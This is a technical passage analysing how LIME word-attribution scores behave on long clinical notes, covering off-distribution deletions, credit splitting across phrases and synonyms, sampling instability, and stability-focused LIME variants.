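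It is harder to assess the claim that the classifier's outputs on such text are unreliable, because "unreliable" could mean several things. It can't simply mean "wrong", because a note with half its words removed doesn't describe any patient's stay and so has no correct answer.

The classifier may be too confident on ungrammatical samples. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Inputs often shrank to one or two words. In one example, a model had to find in a paragraph what Tesla spent Astor's money on. When the question was reduced to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's score on this reading task fell from 81 to 32 when they were given the shortened questions.

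Feng and colleagues attribute models' confidence on nonsensical inputs to training, which never teaches a model to be uncertain about them. Their procedure searches for deletions that preserve the prediction, whereas LIME deletes words at random, so their result shows that a model can keep its prediction on nonsensical input, but not how often LIME would produce such input. The models they tested also predate BERT. When a model ignores a word that a human reader would need, Feng and colleagues treat this as a failure of the model, which an explanation should expose.

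Another meaning is that the output is arbitrary. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a careful version of this argument in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, starting with an objection to the usual one. Critics say that when a prediction changes after a deletion, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the text caused the change. Hase and colleagues reply that for a given trained model there are no separate causes to distinguish, because removing the words is what changed the output. A different model, trained on such fragments, might have responded differently.

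This is a strong reply, and it means that LIME can be faithful to even strange behaviour by a classifier on broken text. Hase and colleagues still object to the scores because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data. On text unlike its training data, the output depends more on accidents such as the model's random initial weights. Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. The method explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token and comparing the outputs. Training for this task never included a lone mask token, so half of the comparison rests on an unfamiliar input.

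They also measured how much accuracy models lose because damaged text is unfamiliar to them. They trained ten copies each of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on two standard datasets of short texts, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting tokens outright lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than hiding the same tokens from the model's attention mechanism. They then trained new BERT models on intact texts and damaged copies with the same labels. Accuracy on damaged text improved by up to 22.9 points, so missing information did not account for all of the original models' lost accuracy.

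Training on damaged text also lowered some scores for explanations. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, removing the words that LIME ranked highest cut the ordinary models' confidence by 52 points on average, compared with 36 points for the models trained on damaged text. A steep deletion curve may therefore partly reflect the strangeness of the text, as well as the importance of the words. However, Hase and colleagues' own objection applies here too, because the two figures describe different models.

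### A classifier that mostly counts words

The argument is weakest when the classifier ignores word order. A model that adds up evidence from individual words treats half a note as less evidence and scores it by the same rule as a whole note. Mardaoui and Garreau's proofs cover models of roughly this kind, which LIME describes correctly. Feng and colleagues argue that a heatmap of word scores implies that the model takes a weighted sum of words, and that such a heatmap can mislead when the model does something else.

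Some clinical classifiers may do little more than count words. *Early Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury in Critical Care Setting* (2018) found that, on a small collection of long notes, neural networks did no better than models that use only word counts. Kemp and colleagues' results varied by task. Their network's first guess at the main discharge diagnosis was right 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the best model that ignored word order. In predicting deaths in hospital, the two kinds of model did equally well with the full record, and the network did slightly worse with notes alone.

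Length of stay seems closer to mortality than to diagnosis, because many parts of a note bear on it and the answer isn't stated under a heading. The kidney-stone classifier also had little chance to learn subtle uses of context from only 467 training notes. This is speculation, and equal accuracy doesn't prove that two models work in the same way. A simple way to test whether a classifier relies on word order is to shuffle the words of a note and run the classifier again. If the prediction changes a lot, the classifier uses word order, which LIME's samples destroy. If it hardly changes, broken grammar is no objection to using LIME on that classifier.

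### Which errors reach the scores

Even if the classifier's outputs on damaged copies are unreliable, errors unrelated to any particular word tend to cancel out when the surrogate is fitted to many copies. An error tied to one word distorts that word's score. For example, the classifier may treat "drain" as a sign of a complicated operation when "removed" has been deleted.

A third kind of error depends only on how much text is missing, and LIME magnifies it by fitting its second regression on ten words. Suppose the probability of a long stay falls from 0.80 for the intact 600-word note to 0.50 for an empty one, regardless of which words are removed. Each displayed score then rises by about 0.02, so a word whose real effect was −0.01 would appear as +0.01.

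Mihaila and colleagues compared LIME's rankings with words that people had marked as important, using a score on which random rankings get 0.5. LIME got 0.51 on film reviews, 0.34 on toxic posts and 0.26 on ungrammatical sentences. Noise would pull all three scores towards 0.5, but the two lower ones mean that LIME consistently ranked the marked words below the others. Deletion is an especially poor probe for the grammar task, because removing words from an ungrammatical sentence seldom repairs it. These comparisons measure plausibility on 150 short texts and BERT-base classifiers, and they don't show whether LIME misdescribed the models.

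### Larger models

Several recent studies have tested damaged text on models far larger than BERT. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study missingness bias, the drift towards one answer as parts of an input disappear. In their opening example, a classifier stops detecting a brain tumour after they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on medical exam questions with words replaced by a placeholder.

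Sridhar and colleagues apply a simple linear correction to the model's output scores, fitted separately for each level of damage, without changing the model itself. The correction reduced the bias, which suggests that much of the distortion is a shift in the final scores that can be fixed without retraining. There is little evidence that it improves explanations of text. In an example with GPT-4o-mini, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine) after the correction and less to "suprapubic". The researchers say that experts would still need to validate the change.

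Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, found the same drift in most of the eight large language models they tested. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When every noun was removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a single answer to 87% of the items in MNLI, a standard dataset, compared with 52% for intact text. It kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing by raw accuracy, and 49% after a correction for its preference for one answer.

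Model size made little difference. Without nouns, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70% of their advantage on MNLI. The result depended on which clues remained. In MNLI, words such as "not" and "never" often signal a contradiction, and removing nouns leaves them in place. On ANLI, a dataset designed to avoid such clues, the models that answer without first reasoning kept no more than 29% of their advantage. A clinical classifier that relies on a few telltale words would presumably also keep its predictions on copies that retain them.

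*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found an effect of model size. Llama-3.3-70B gave equivalent output after up to 87% of the characters in its prompt were removed, while Llama-3.1-8B tolerated the loss of about half. But the experiment looked for text that could be removed without changing the output. LIME doesn't choose its deletions this way, so these figures are weak evidence of how a model would handle LIME's samples.

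*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a different difficulty. It argues that deletion tests are unsuitable for large language models because the models may disregard the input and answer from stored knowledge. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis provide some evidence for this in biomedicine. When they gave models yes/no research questions without the passages containing the evidence, the models kept 64–89% of their advantage over guessing.

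None of these experiments deleted random words from hospital notes, so it is unknown how large models respond to LIME's samples of such notes. A model's stored knowledge can't supply a particular patient's length of stay, but it can fill gaps in a note. If LIME deletes "diabetes" but leaves "metformin", a diabetes drug, a large model can infer the diagnosis and give the same prediction as before. LIME would then score "diabetes" close to zero, even if the model had relied on that word in the intact note.

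## Why credit spreads thinly over many words

Even if the classifier handled every damaged copy sensibly and LIME could query it on unlimited copies, the scores for individual words could still be small. LIME gives each word a single number, but a classifier may respond to a phrase only when the phrase is complete, or may detect the same fact in five different places. In both cases several words share the credit, and for simple classifiers we can calculate each word's share.

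### What counts as a diffuse attribution

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), which collects definitions of explanation properties, gives entropy, −Σ p ln p, as a standard measure of how thinly an attribution's scores are spread. Here p is the absolute value of a word's score divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the scores. Ten words with equal scores have an entropy of 2.30. If one word holds 91% of the total and nine others hold 1% each, the entropy is only 0.50.

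Entropy depends on how many words go into the sum, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares methods on lists of equal length. The ten words LIME displays can never have an entropy above 2.30, even if two hundred others scored nearly as high, so a fair measurement has to use the regression on all the words. An explanation with low entropy can still be wrong. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that an image explanation concentrated on the object can have similar concentration statistics to one concentrated on a few noise pixels.

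Thinly spread scores are correct when the classifier relies on many words. For the toy classifier from earlier, which outputs the share of a note's 600 words still present, a correct explanation has 600 tiny scores. Entropy can't distinguish this case from a bad explanation because it is calculated from the scores alone. Effective complexity is a measure that also uses the classifier's output. It is the smallest number of top-ranked words that must stay for the classifier's performance to remain within a chosen tolerance. If five words are enough to preserve a prediction while the scores spread over two hundred, the classifier didn't need most of the words that got credit. If five words aren't enough, the result is harder to interpret, since a note cut down to five words is off-manifold text and the prediction may change for that reason.

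Too few samples can also make an attribution look diffuse. Hundreds of words that should score zero then get small random scores, which shrink as LIME draws more samples. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "attribution dilution" and defines it as an estimate whose variance explodes when there are too few samples for the number of words. The spreading described below, by contrast, remains however many samples LIME draws.

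Finally, a long list can make credit look spread out when it isn't. LIME shows ten words by default, even when the prediction depends on only two. A reader who looks at the order of the words but not the size of their scores may mistake the other eight for evidence.

LIME sometimes spreads credit less than other methods do. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explanation methods on business documents such as forms and receipts. LIME was among the best on measures of concentration, and KernelSHAP was the worst. The study used only 200 samples per explanation and no clinical notes, so the ranking may not carry over. But it counts against any claim that only LIME spreads credit thinly.

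### Phrases that count only when complete

Miok and colleagues give "chronic kidney disease" as an example of a medical concept that single-word scores fail to capture. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if all three words are present and 0 otherwise. Mardaoui and Garreau worked out LIME's scores for any classifier of this type, where all p words in a given set must be present.

The calculation is simplest when the bandwidth is so large that every damaged copy counts equally. In a long note, all p words survive in about 1/(p + 1) of the copies. All p survive together with one further word in about 1/(p + 2). By Mardaoui and Garreau's formula, the score of a word in the set exceeds that of any other word by an amount proportional to the difference between these two fractions, which is 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). For a set of one word the score has to be 1, and the difference is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so the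 constant of proportionality is 6. The words outside the set score close to zero in a long note. Each word in the set therefore gets about

6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2))

This gives a coefficient of 1 for a single word, 0.5 for each of two, 0.3 for each of three and 0.2 for each of four. "Chronic", "kidney" and "disease" get 0.3 each, yet deleting any one of them from the intact note would lower the output from 1 to 0. A reader who takes LIME's coefficients as changes in probability, as its guide suggests, would underestimate the effect of each deletion more than threefold.

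The three scores add up to 0.9, although the whole phrase is worth 1. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that LIME's scores, unlike SHAP's, need not sum to the change in the prediction. SHAP would also split the credit, giving each word a third, but its scores would add up to 1.

Sharing credit among words can also change their ranking. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their separate explanations. A classifier might add 0.4 to its output for the complete phrase "chronic kidney disease" and 0.2 for the word "stent". LIME then gives each word of the phrase 0.12 and "stent" 0.20, so "stent" ranks first although the phrase adds more to the output. If the classifier also adds 0.2 for "kidney stone", "kidney" gets another 0.10 and ranks first with 0.22, even though it has no effect on the output on its own.

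Function words can rank highly for the same reason. Miok and colleagues mention "admit for observation" as another phrase that single-word scores miss. If a classifier responds only to the complete phrase, "for" gets the same score as "admit" and "observation". A doctor would find "for" absurd as evidence, but its score would be correct. This can't explain every function word on a list of top words, but some may be there because they belong to a phrase.

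### Why the scores shrink

In a long note, a more intuitive way to get the same scores is to average each word's effect across the damaged copies, counting each copy in proportion to its influence. As defined earlier, a copy's influence is its weight times the share of words it has lost times the share it has kept. The presence of "chronic" changes the output only in copies that still have both "kidney" and "disease", where it changes it by 1. When all copies have equal weight, those copies supply 30% of the influence, so "chronic" scores 0.3.

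LIME's default weights favour copies that have lost fewer words, which more often keep both partners. By the same calculation, copies with both partners supply 43% of the influence, and the score rises to 0.43. Most of the average still comes from copies in which "chronic" could not have mattered because at least one of its partners was missing. For a pair of words, copies that keep the partner supply 63% of the influence.

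Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, describe the same dilution for SHAP-style averages over whole sentences and passages. In their example, a language model has to decide whether Alice or Charlie is taller. The sentence "Alice is taller than Bob" helps a lot if the text also includes "Bob is taller than Charlie", and much less if it doesn't. Averaging over both situations lowers the sentence's score. They therefore average only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%.

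This would restore "chronic" to a score of 1, but the score would then measure how much a word matters in the contexts where it has the most effect. For a clinical note, those contexts may be ones that no doctor would write. A word that matters only in nearly empty copies of the note could score highly.

### Evidence that a note states several times

A note might convey kidney failure in five ways at once: the diagnosis itself, the abbreviation "ESRD" (end-stage renal disease), a very high creatinine value, sevelamer (a drug that many dialysis patients take), and a plan for dialysis. For simplicity, we assume that each is a single word and that any one is enough for the classifier to return 1.

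This case follows by symmetry from Mardaoui and Garreau's result, although they don't treat it. The classifier returns 0 only if all five words are missing. LIME is equally likely to delete any number of words from one to all of them, so with equal weights it deletes words in almost the same pattern as it keeps them. "All five are missing" therefore behaves like "all five are present" with deleting and keeping swapped. Deleting one of r such words scores 6/((r + 1)(r + 2)) towards an output of 0, so keeping it scores the same towards an output of 1. For r = 5, the score is about 0.14.

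The default weights break the symmetry by giving more weight to copies with fewer words removed. In those copies, at least one of the other four wordings usually remains, so the fifth makes no difference. The table gives each word's score under both sets of weights, calculated for a long note with unlimited samples and a regression on all the words.

| Number of words | All required, equal weights | All required, default weights | Any one suffices, equal weights | Any one suffices, default weights |
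|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

At the default setting, each sign of kidney failure gets 0.05. The five scores add up to about 0.25, a quarter of the words' combined effect. A word with a third of that combined effect, but no substitutes elsewhere in the note, would outrank each of them. The more ways a doctor records the same fact, the less credit each one gets, which is a drawback in a method meant to find the main evidence in a note.

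The split can be uneven. If the explicit diagnosis reads "renal failure" and counts only when both words are present, while the other four signs remain single words, the same averaging (with equal weights) gives "renal" and "failure" about 0.04 each and the other signs about 0.18 each. The diagnosis ranks last only because it is written as two words.

LIME splits credit between different wordings of the same thing, and between different capitalizations of the same word. If either "Dialysis" or "dialysis" is enough for the classifier, each gets 0.37 at the default weights. Identical copies of a word don't split credit under LIME's default setting, which deletes all of them together.

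The MDACE records give some idea of how often notes offer interchangeable evidence. For the code for ordinary high blood pressure, Beckh and colleagues count 133 marked passages but only 8 distinct strings, including "hypertension", "HTN" and "hypertensive". One team of coders marked just enough text to justify each code, which came to 11.3 passages per document. Another team marked all the evidence it could find and averaged 31.4. The teams followed different coding rules and only partly covered the same notes, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that notes contain far more evidence than a coder needs. A classifier may not treat the extra evidence as interchangeable, since it may have learned to respond to "hypertension" and ignore "HTN".

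There may be no better single-word score. One alternative is to delete each word on its own from the intact note and record the change. That gives "chronic", "kidney" and "disease" a score of 1 each, but it gives all five signs of kidney failure a score of zero. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to this method, which they call leave-one-out. They note that when either of two passages is enough to produce an answer, removing one may hardly change the output. SHAP would give each of the five signs 0.2. LIME, leave-one-out and SHAP all measure something reasonable, but none of their scores shows that the five words are substitutes.

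### Scoring combinations of words

One direct way to convey this is to score combinations of words as well as single words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this for inputs of up to about a thousand words or sentences. Its opening example is a review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the two together as a double negative. Here, a negative score for a combination signals redundancy, meaning the parts add less together than they would separately. "Chronic kidney disease" should then score positive as a combination, and combinations of the five signs of kidney failure should score negative.

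Scoring every combination of words in a long text is impractical, since 600 words already make 179,700 pairs. Kang and colleagues rely on the observation that a few combinations often drive a model's output, and they acknowledge that their method can fail when this isn't so. On long inputs from three non-clinical datasets, it reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than single-word methods. They measured this on randomly masked text, so the result shows that the method better describes how models respond to masked inputs. A simpler approach is to delete whole phrases together, which would give "chronic kidney disease" a single score of 1 but would not help with evidence scattered across a note.

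### Simple models on which LIME finds the right words

Sharing credit among the right words is a much smaller fault than giving it to the wrong ones. In the examples so far, every word that matters scores well above the words that don't, and Mardaoui and Garreau prove that this holds beyond these examples.

One of their examples is a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Written with ones and zeros for the presence of each word, the rule is

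food + about × everything − food × about × everything

When a model is a sum of simpler functions, LIME's score for each word is the sum of the word's scores for those functions. With equal weights, "food" therefore gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the other two words get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. "Food" should get the larger score because it is enough by itself. Mardaoui and Garreau found that, on a deeper tree, words used at several branching points received larger scores.

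A similar result holds for linear models that score a document by TF-IDF, a word count that gives less weight to words common across the collection. With equal weights, a long document and no dominant word, LIME's score is about 1.36 times the word's true contribution. The factor exceeds 1 because the usual TF-IDF calculation rescales each document to a standard length, so deleting some words increases the values of those that remain. LIME still ranks the words correctly because the factor is the same for every word.

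In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) compared LIME with Anchors, a method that looks for the shortest set of words sufficient to preserve a prediction. They used a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". LIME gave the highest score to "good" and smaller, equal scores to "not" and "bad". Anchors returned only "good". On logistic models, where the true contribution of each word is known, LIME identified the most important words better than Anchors.

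These results are good evidence that LIME's basic procedure is sound, but they cover a narrow range. The classifiers ignore word order, and the theory leaves out LIME's second regression on ten words. Mardaoui and Garreau tested the "food" rule on a review with only 35 distinct words, while a discharge summary has hundreds. They also could not prove that a word the model ignores always gets a score of exactly zero, although ignored features do in LIME's version for tables.

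Still, the theorems narrow down why an explanation might be full of "and" and underscores. Shared credit alone would give relevant words low scores, and would raise the score of a function word only if it belonged to a phrase that matters to the classifier. If irrelevant words outrank relevant ones, there must also be another cause, such as sampling noise, text moving into the context window, or a classifier that actually uses those words.

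### The deletion test on 20 notes

In *Challenges*, Miok and colleagues tested how much LIME's top words matter to the kidney-stone classifier. They took the ten words LIME ranked highest in each of 20 discharge summaries. They removed these one at a time, in order of rank, and recorded the probability of the class the model had originally predicted. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen words.

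Removing the top one or two words typically made the probability fall sharply, but after the top three or four, further removals changed it little. Removing random words lowered it more gradually. Miok and colleagues conclude that a few words drive the prediction and that a reader who studies the whole list risks overinterpreting the rest.

They also cite the test as evidence of "dilution through averaging", but it is weak evidence for that. A deletion curve uses only the order of the words, so it doesn't show how thinly the scores are spread. If anything, the result counts against a diffuse explanation, because a small set of words accounted for most of the change. The invented curves below show what several kinds of evidence would look like in such a test, assuming that LIME ranks the relevant words first.

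| Words removed | One phrase of three words | Five interchangeable wordings | Many small contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| one | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| three | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| five | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The reported pattern looks most like what happens when a prediction depends on a whole phrase, such as "chronic kidney disease". Once "chronic" is gone, removing "kidney" and "disease" has no further effect, even though the prediction depended on both. The flat part of a curve therefore doesn't prove that the later words are filler. Miok and colleagues read the pattern as one or two strong words followed by filler, which would look much the same.

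The test is more encouraging for LIME than the rest of the paper is. Removing ten words from a note of several hundred leaves it mostly intact, so the objection to off-manifold text applies much less here than to LIME's own samples. The top-ranked words mattered more than random ones, so LIME's ranking captured something about how the classifier treats the real note.

How much more they mattered is unclear, because Miok and colleagues describe the curves without reporting the areas under them, and 20 notes is a small sample. They also don't say whether they removed every occurrence of each word. If they did, the comparison favours LIME, because its lists contain words like "and" and "no", which may occur dozens of times in a note, whereas a word drawn at random from the vocabulary often occurs only once. Random words matched for frequency would have been a fairer baseline.

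Separating filler from the missing halves of phrases would take only ten more queries per note, each deleting one of the ten words from the full note. Deleting a word that completes a phrase should lower the prediction sharply, and deleting filler should barely change it. Deleting one of several interchangeable wordings would also barely change it, so the last step would be to delete all the apparently harmless words together and check whether the prediction changes.

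## How many samples a long note needs

Some of the filler in LIME's top ten may have got there by chance. LIME randomly damages new copies of the note each time it runs, so a second run on the same note and classifier can return different scores, and sometimes different words. According to *Green LIME* (2025), this instability is the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed makes every run return the same list, but the sampling error remains because LIME is reusing the same copies.

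### Where the disagreement comes from

The classifier normally gives the same answer to the same text, so the runs differ only in which words LIME deletes. Suppose "stent" has no effect on a prediction that depends partly on the complete phrase "chronic kidney disease". The surrogate model can score the three words separately but can't represent the phrase, so its output is too high for some copies and too low for others. If its output happens to be too low on average for the copies that keep "stent", the word gets a positive score. In the next run it may get a negative one.

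For a rough idea of the size of these errors, take a note with 600 distinct words and 5,000 copies of equal weight, and assume that the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1. Standard regression theory, combined with a constant from Mardaoui and Garreau, gives each word's score a standard error (its typical chance error) of about

0.1 × √(6 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0035

The largest of nearly 600 such errors is usually a little over three standard errors from zero, so the highest-scoring irrelevant word gets a score of about 0.01, positive or negative, by chance. The figure of 0.1 is an assumption, and the chance scores are proportional to it. LIME's default weights raise the standard error slightly, to about 0.004.

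If only four words in the note have real scores well above 0.01, chance determines the other six words in the top ten. Two runs would then share those four words and almost no others, or about a quarter of the 16 different words in their combined lists.

The formula doesn't include the number of words, so a 30-word review with the same residuals has the same standard error. The highest score an irrelevant word gets by chance is about 0.008 in the review, compared with 0.01 in the note. Length does harm mainly by shrinking the real scores. If a classifier outputs the share of words still present, each word's real score is 0.033 in the review but 0.0017 in the note, which is less than the standard error. Scores shrink further when words share credit. If kidney failure adds 0.2 to a prediction and five interchangeable words convey it, each gets about 0.01, no more than an irrelevant word can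 get by chance.

LIME's second regression, on the ten selected words, reuses the copies that were used to select them, so it doesn't correct for chance in the selection. It can also make chance selections look convincing. For the classifier that outputs the share of words present, a little noise determines which ten of the 600 equally important words LIME displays. Each of the ten gets the inflated score of about 0.07, twenty times the standard error, but the next run would display almost entirely different words with equally large scores.

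### When there are fewer copies than words

The estimate above assumes far more copies than words. With fewer copies than words, many sets of scores fit the data equally well. Suppose LIME has only the intact note, with a probability of 0.90, and one copy that lacks both "ureteral" and "and", with a probability of 0.50. The drop of 0.40 could come from either word. A small ridge penalty favours an equal split, because 0.2² + 0.2² is less than 0.4², so "and" gets the same score as "ureteral".

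With 500 copies of a 600-word note, the same ambiguity affects many combinations of words. The surrogate can match the classifier on nearly every copy and still have the wrong scores, so a close fit doesn't show that the scores are right. Having slightly more copies than words isn't much better. The table extends the estimate for the 600-word note to other numbers of copies, assuming equal weights and no penalty.

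| Damaged copies | Standard error of a score | Luckiest irrelevant word |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.0037 | 0.012 |
| 50,000 | 0.0011 | 0.004 |

LIME's default of 5,000 perturbed samples is ample for a note with 600 distinct words. The default is less adequate when LIME masks each position separately, because LIME then needs a score for every occurrence of every word. The longest discharge summary in MIMIC-IV has nearly six words for every sample LIME draws by default.

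### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores settle down if the number of copies is large enough. Let β be the scores LIME would reach with unlimited copies, β̂ the scores it finds with n copies, and M a limit on the size of the classifier's output, which is 1 for a probability. Choose a tolerance ε smaller than M and an acceptable risk η. The distance between β̂ and β is then at least ε with probability no greater than η, provided that

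n ≳ max{ M² d<sup>9</sup> e<sup>10/ν²</sup>, M d<sup>5</sup> e<sup>5/ν²</sup> } × log(8d/η) / ε²

Here d is the number of distinct words, ν is the bandwidth, and ≳ leaves out a numerical constant. The number of copies that guarantees a stable answer grows with the ninth power of the vocabulary size, and extremely fast as the bandwidth shrinks.

The theorem gives a number of copies that is always sufficient, but far fewer may do, so it is not a reliable forecast of how many a note needs. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the first term is about 3 × 10<sup>94</sup> for a note with 600 distinct words, before allowing for the constant or the tolerance. For a 30-word review it is about 6 × 10<sup>82</sup>, yet Mardaoui and Garreau got fairly steady scores on reviews of that size with 5,000 copies. With 50 copies, the scores varied wildly.

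The bound is so loose because the proof allows for the worst case at several steps. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the dependence on d is too pessimistic. They tested a linear model on a review with a larger vocabulary and saw no visible loss of accuracy, but they give the review's size as 52 distinct words in the paper's main text and 537 in a caption. The larger number would make it comparable to a discharge summary. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves a similar theorem for LIME's image version, with d<sup>7</sup> e<sup>4/ν²</sup> in place of d<sup>9</sup> e<sup>10/ν²</sup>, and also describes the control it gives as quite poor when d is large.

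The theorem also leaves out the ridge penalty, on the assumption that the text has only a few dozen distinct words. A long note has many more, but the penalty probably still has little effect at the default settings. With 600 distinct words and 5,000 copies, a penalty of 1 should shrink the scores by less than 1%, though with 700 copies it could change them substantially.

### Tests on pathology reports and shorter texts

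The most relevant evidence on medical text comes from Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*. They trained a convolutional neural network on about a million cancer pathology reports from registries in Louisiana and Kentucky, each trimmed to at most 3,000 words. With 5,000 perturbed copies per report, LIME's explanations changed from run to run. After re-running LIME on hundreds of reports, they judged that about 50,000 copies were close to the minimum for repeatable results.

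That increased the computing time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. They estimated that LIME would need about 80 hours for 1,000 reports. They switched to a method based on the network's gradients, which took 50 minutes for the same number but needs access to the model's internals.

Dhaubhadel and colleagues chose 50,000 copies by inspection and don't report a stability score, so the figure isn't a general rule. They also asked for the top 40 words, and a list that long includes more weak words whose order can change. Their description suggests that LIME masked each position separately, which would mean up to 3,000 scores per report. With residuals of 0.1, going from 5,000 to 50,000 copies would then cut the standard error from about 0.006 to 0.001, so the kind of improvement they observed is plausible.

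The earlier *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) measured the instability on shorter texts. It explained the predictions of BERT and two related models using 1,000 to 7,000 copies, and compared each explanation with one from 5,000 copies.

| Texts | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
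| Sentences from a gender-bias dataset | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |

The longest texts had the least stable explanations, but the two shorter sets don't follow the pattern. On film reviews, small changes in the number of copies made a larger difference below about 4,000 copies than above it. In a separate comparison of explanations for unchanged reviews, using 4,500 copies, an average of about 82% of the top five words stayed in the top five.

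Burger and colleagues also criticize earlier work for using only 500 copies, which exaggerates LIME's instability. They didn't test numbers well above 5,000 because that would have taken too much computation. Even their film reviews are much shorter than a discharge summary. They used ELI5's version of LIME, so their percentages may not apply exactly to the original software.

Anyone can run the same kind of check on a long note by repeating LIME with different random seeds. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures consistency as the average rank correlation between pairs of runs. On a 600-word note, that average would mostly reflect changes in the order of irrelevant words, so the overlap between the runs' top-ten word lists is probably more useful. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that a modest number of runs is usually enough to estimate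 LIME's stability, although five runs made the features of one dataset look more clearly separated than they were.

### Variants of LIME designed for stability

*Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), lists instability as one of five problems the variants are meant to solve. One variant, S-LIME (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021), sets the number of copies while it runs. It builds the explanation one feature at a time, and at each step it compares the two leading candidates and estimates the probability that a new run would reverse their order. If that probability is too high, the algorithm draws more copies and starts again. For example, suppose that with 5,000 copies the leader is ahead by 0.8 standard errors, and the user wants 95% confidence, which requires 1.645. S-LIME would increase the number of copies to 5,000 × (1.645 / 0.8)², or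 about 21,000. An upper limit on the number of copies stops the process when two features are practically tied.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a neural network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from MIMIC-III data. Its input was 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, or 600 numbers in all. They ran each method 20 times on two patients and compared the selected features by the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Ordinary LIME scored between 0.17 and 0.37, and S-LIME between 0.78 and 1.00. But LIME had 1,000 samples and S-LIME could use up to 100,000, so most of the gain may come from the extra samples. The advantage of S-LIME is that users don't have to guess how many samples they need in advance.

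Ordinary LIME draws many heavily altered copies and then gives them little weight. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) builds the weights into the sampling, so lightly altered copies are drawn more often and all copies count equally. In the paper's tests on images, LIME's Jaccard index was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME was stable with 200 to 400.

The improvement on notes would probably be much smaller. Tan and colleagues trace the instability to tiny weights, which let the ridge penalty dominate. Under the image formula they analyse, a sample with half of 20 regions removed has a weight of around 10<sup>−70</sup>. But in LIME's text version, a copy missing half its distinct words has a weight of 0.50. For a 600-word note at the default bandwidth, drawing copies in proportion to their weights would reduce the number needed by only about a quarter.

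BayLIME replaces LIME's ordinary regression with a Bayesian one, which can combine the samples with prior beliefs about the scores. A strong prior makes repeated runs give similar scores because each run depends less on its own samples, but if the prior is wrong, the scores will be consistently wrong.

DLIME replaces random samples with real examples. It clusters the training data and fits the surrogate to the examples closest to the one it is explaining, so every run gives the same result. Zhou and colleagues point out that it needs access to the training data and works poorly when few examples are nearby. For notes, it would have the advantage of using intact text. But the kidney-stone dataset has only 467 summaries, fewer than the 600 distinct words in the example note, so the scores would again have no unique solution. The neighbouring notes also describe other patients, and many would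 lack the words that need explaining.

It is hard to tell which variant is best because many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME, and Knab and colleagues found no available code for about half of the methods they reviewed.

### Stable answers from broken text

Extra copies reduce only the errors that vary from run to run. If deletion pulls unseen text into the context window, or if the second regression inflates the scores of the ten selected words, a larger sample reproduces the same distortion more precisely. For example, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compared ordinary LIME on images with two variants that fill removed regions with realistic content. Ordinary LIME's samples were the least realistic, but its rankings were the most consistent over ten runs on each of 100 images. Their average agreement was 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.852 and 0.723 for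 the variants.

The same could happen with "drain" in the earlier example, which scored about +0.01 even though it counted against a long stay in the intact note. With 50,000 copies, LIME would give it a positive score in almost every run, so a doctor who repeated the analysis as a check would almost always get the same misleading answer.

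## What clinicians and auditors can do with the scores

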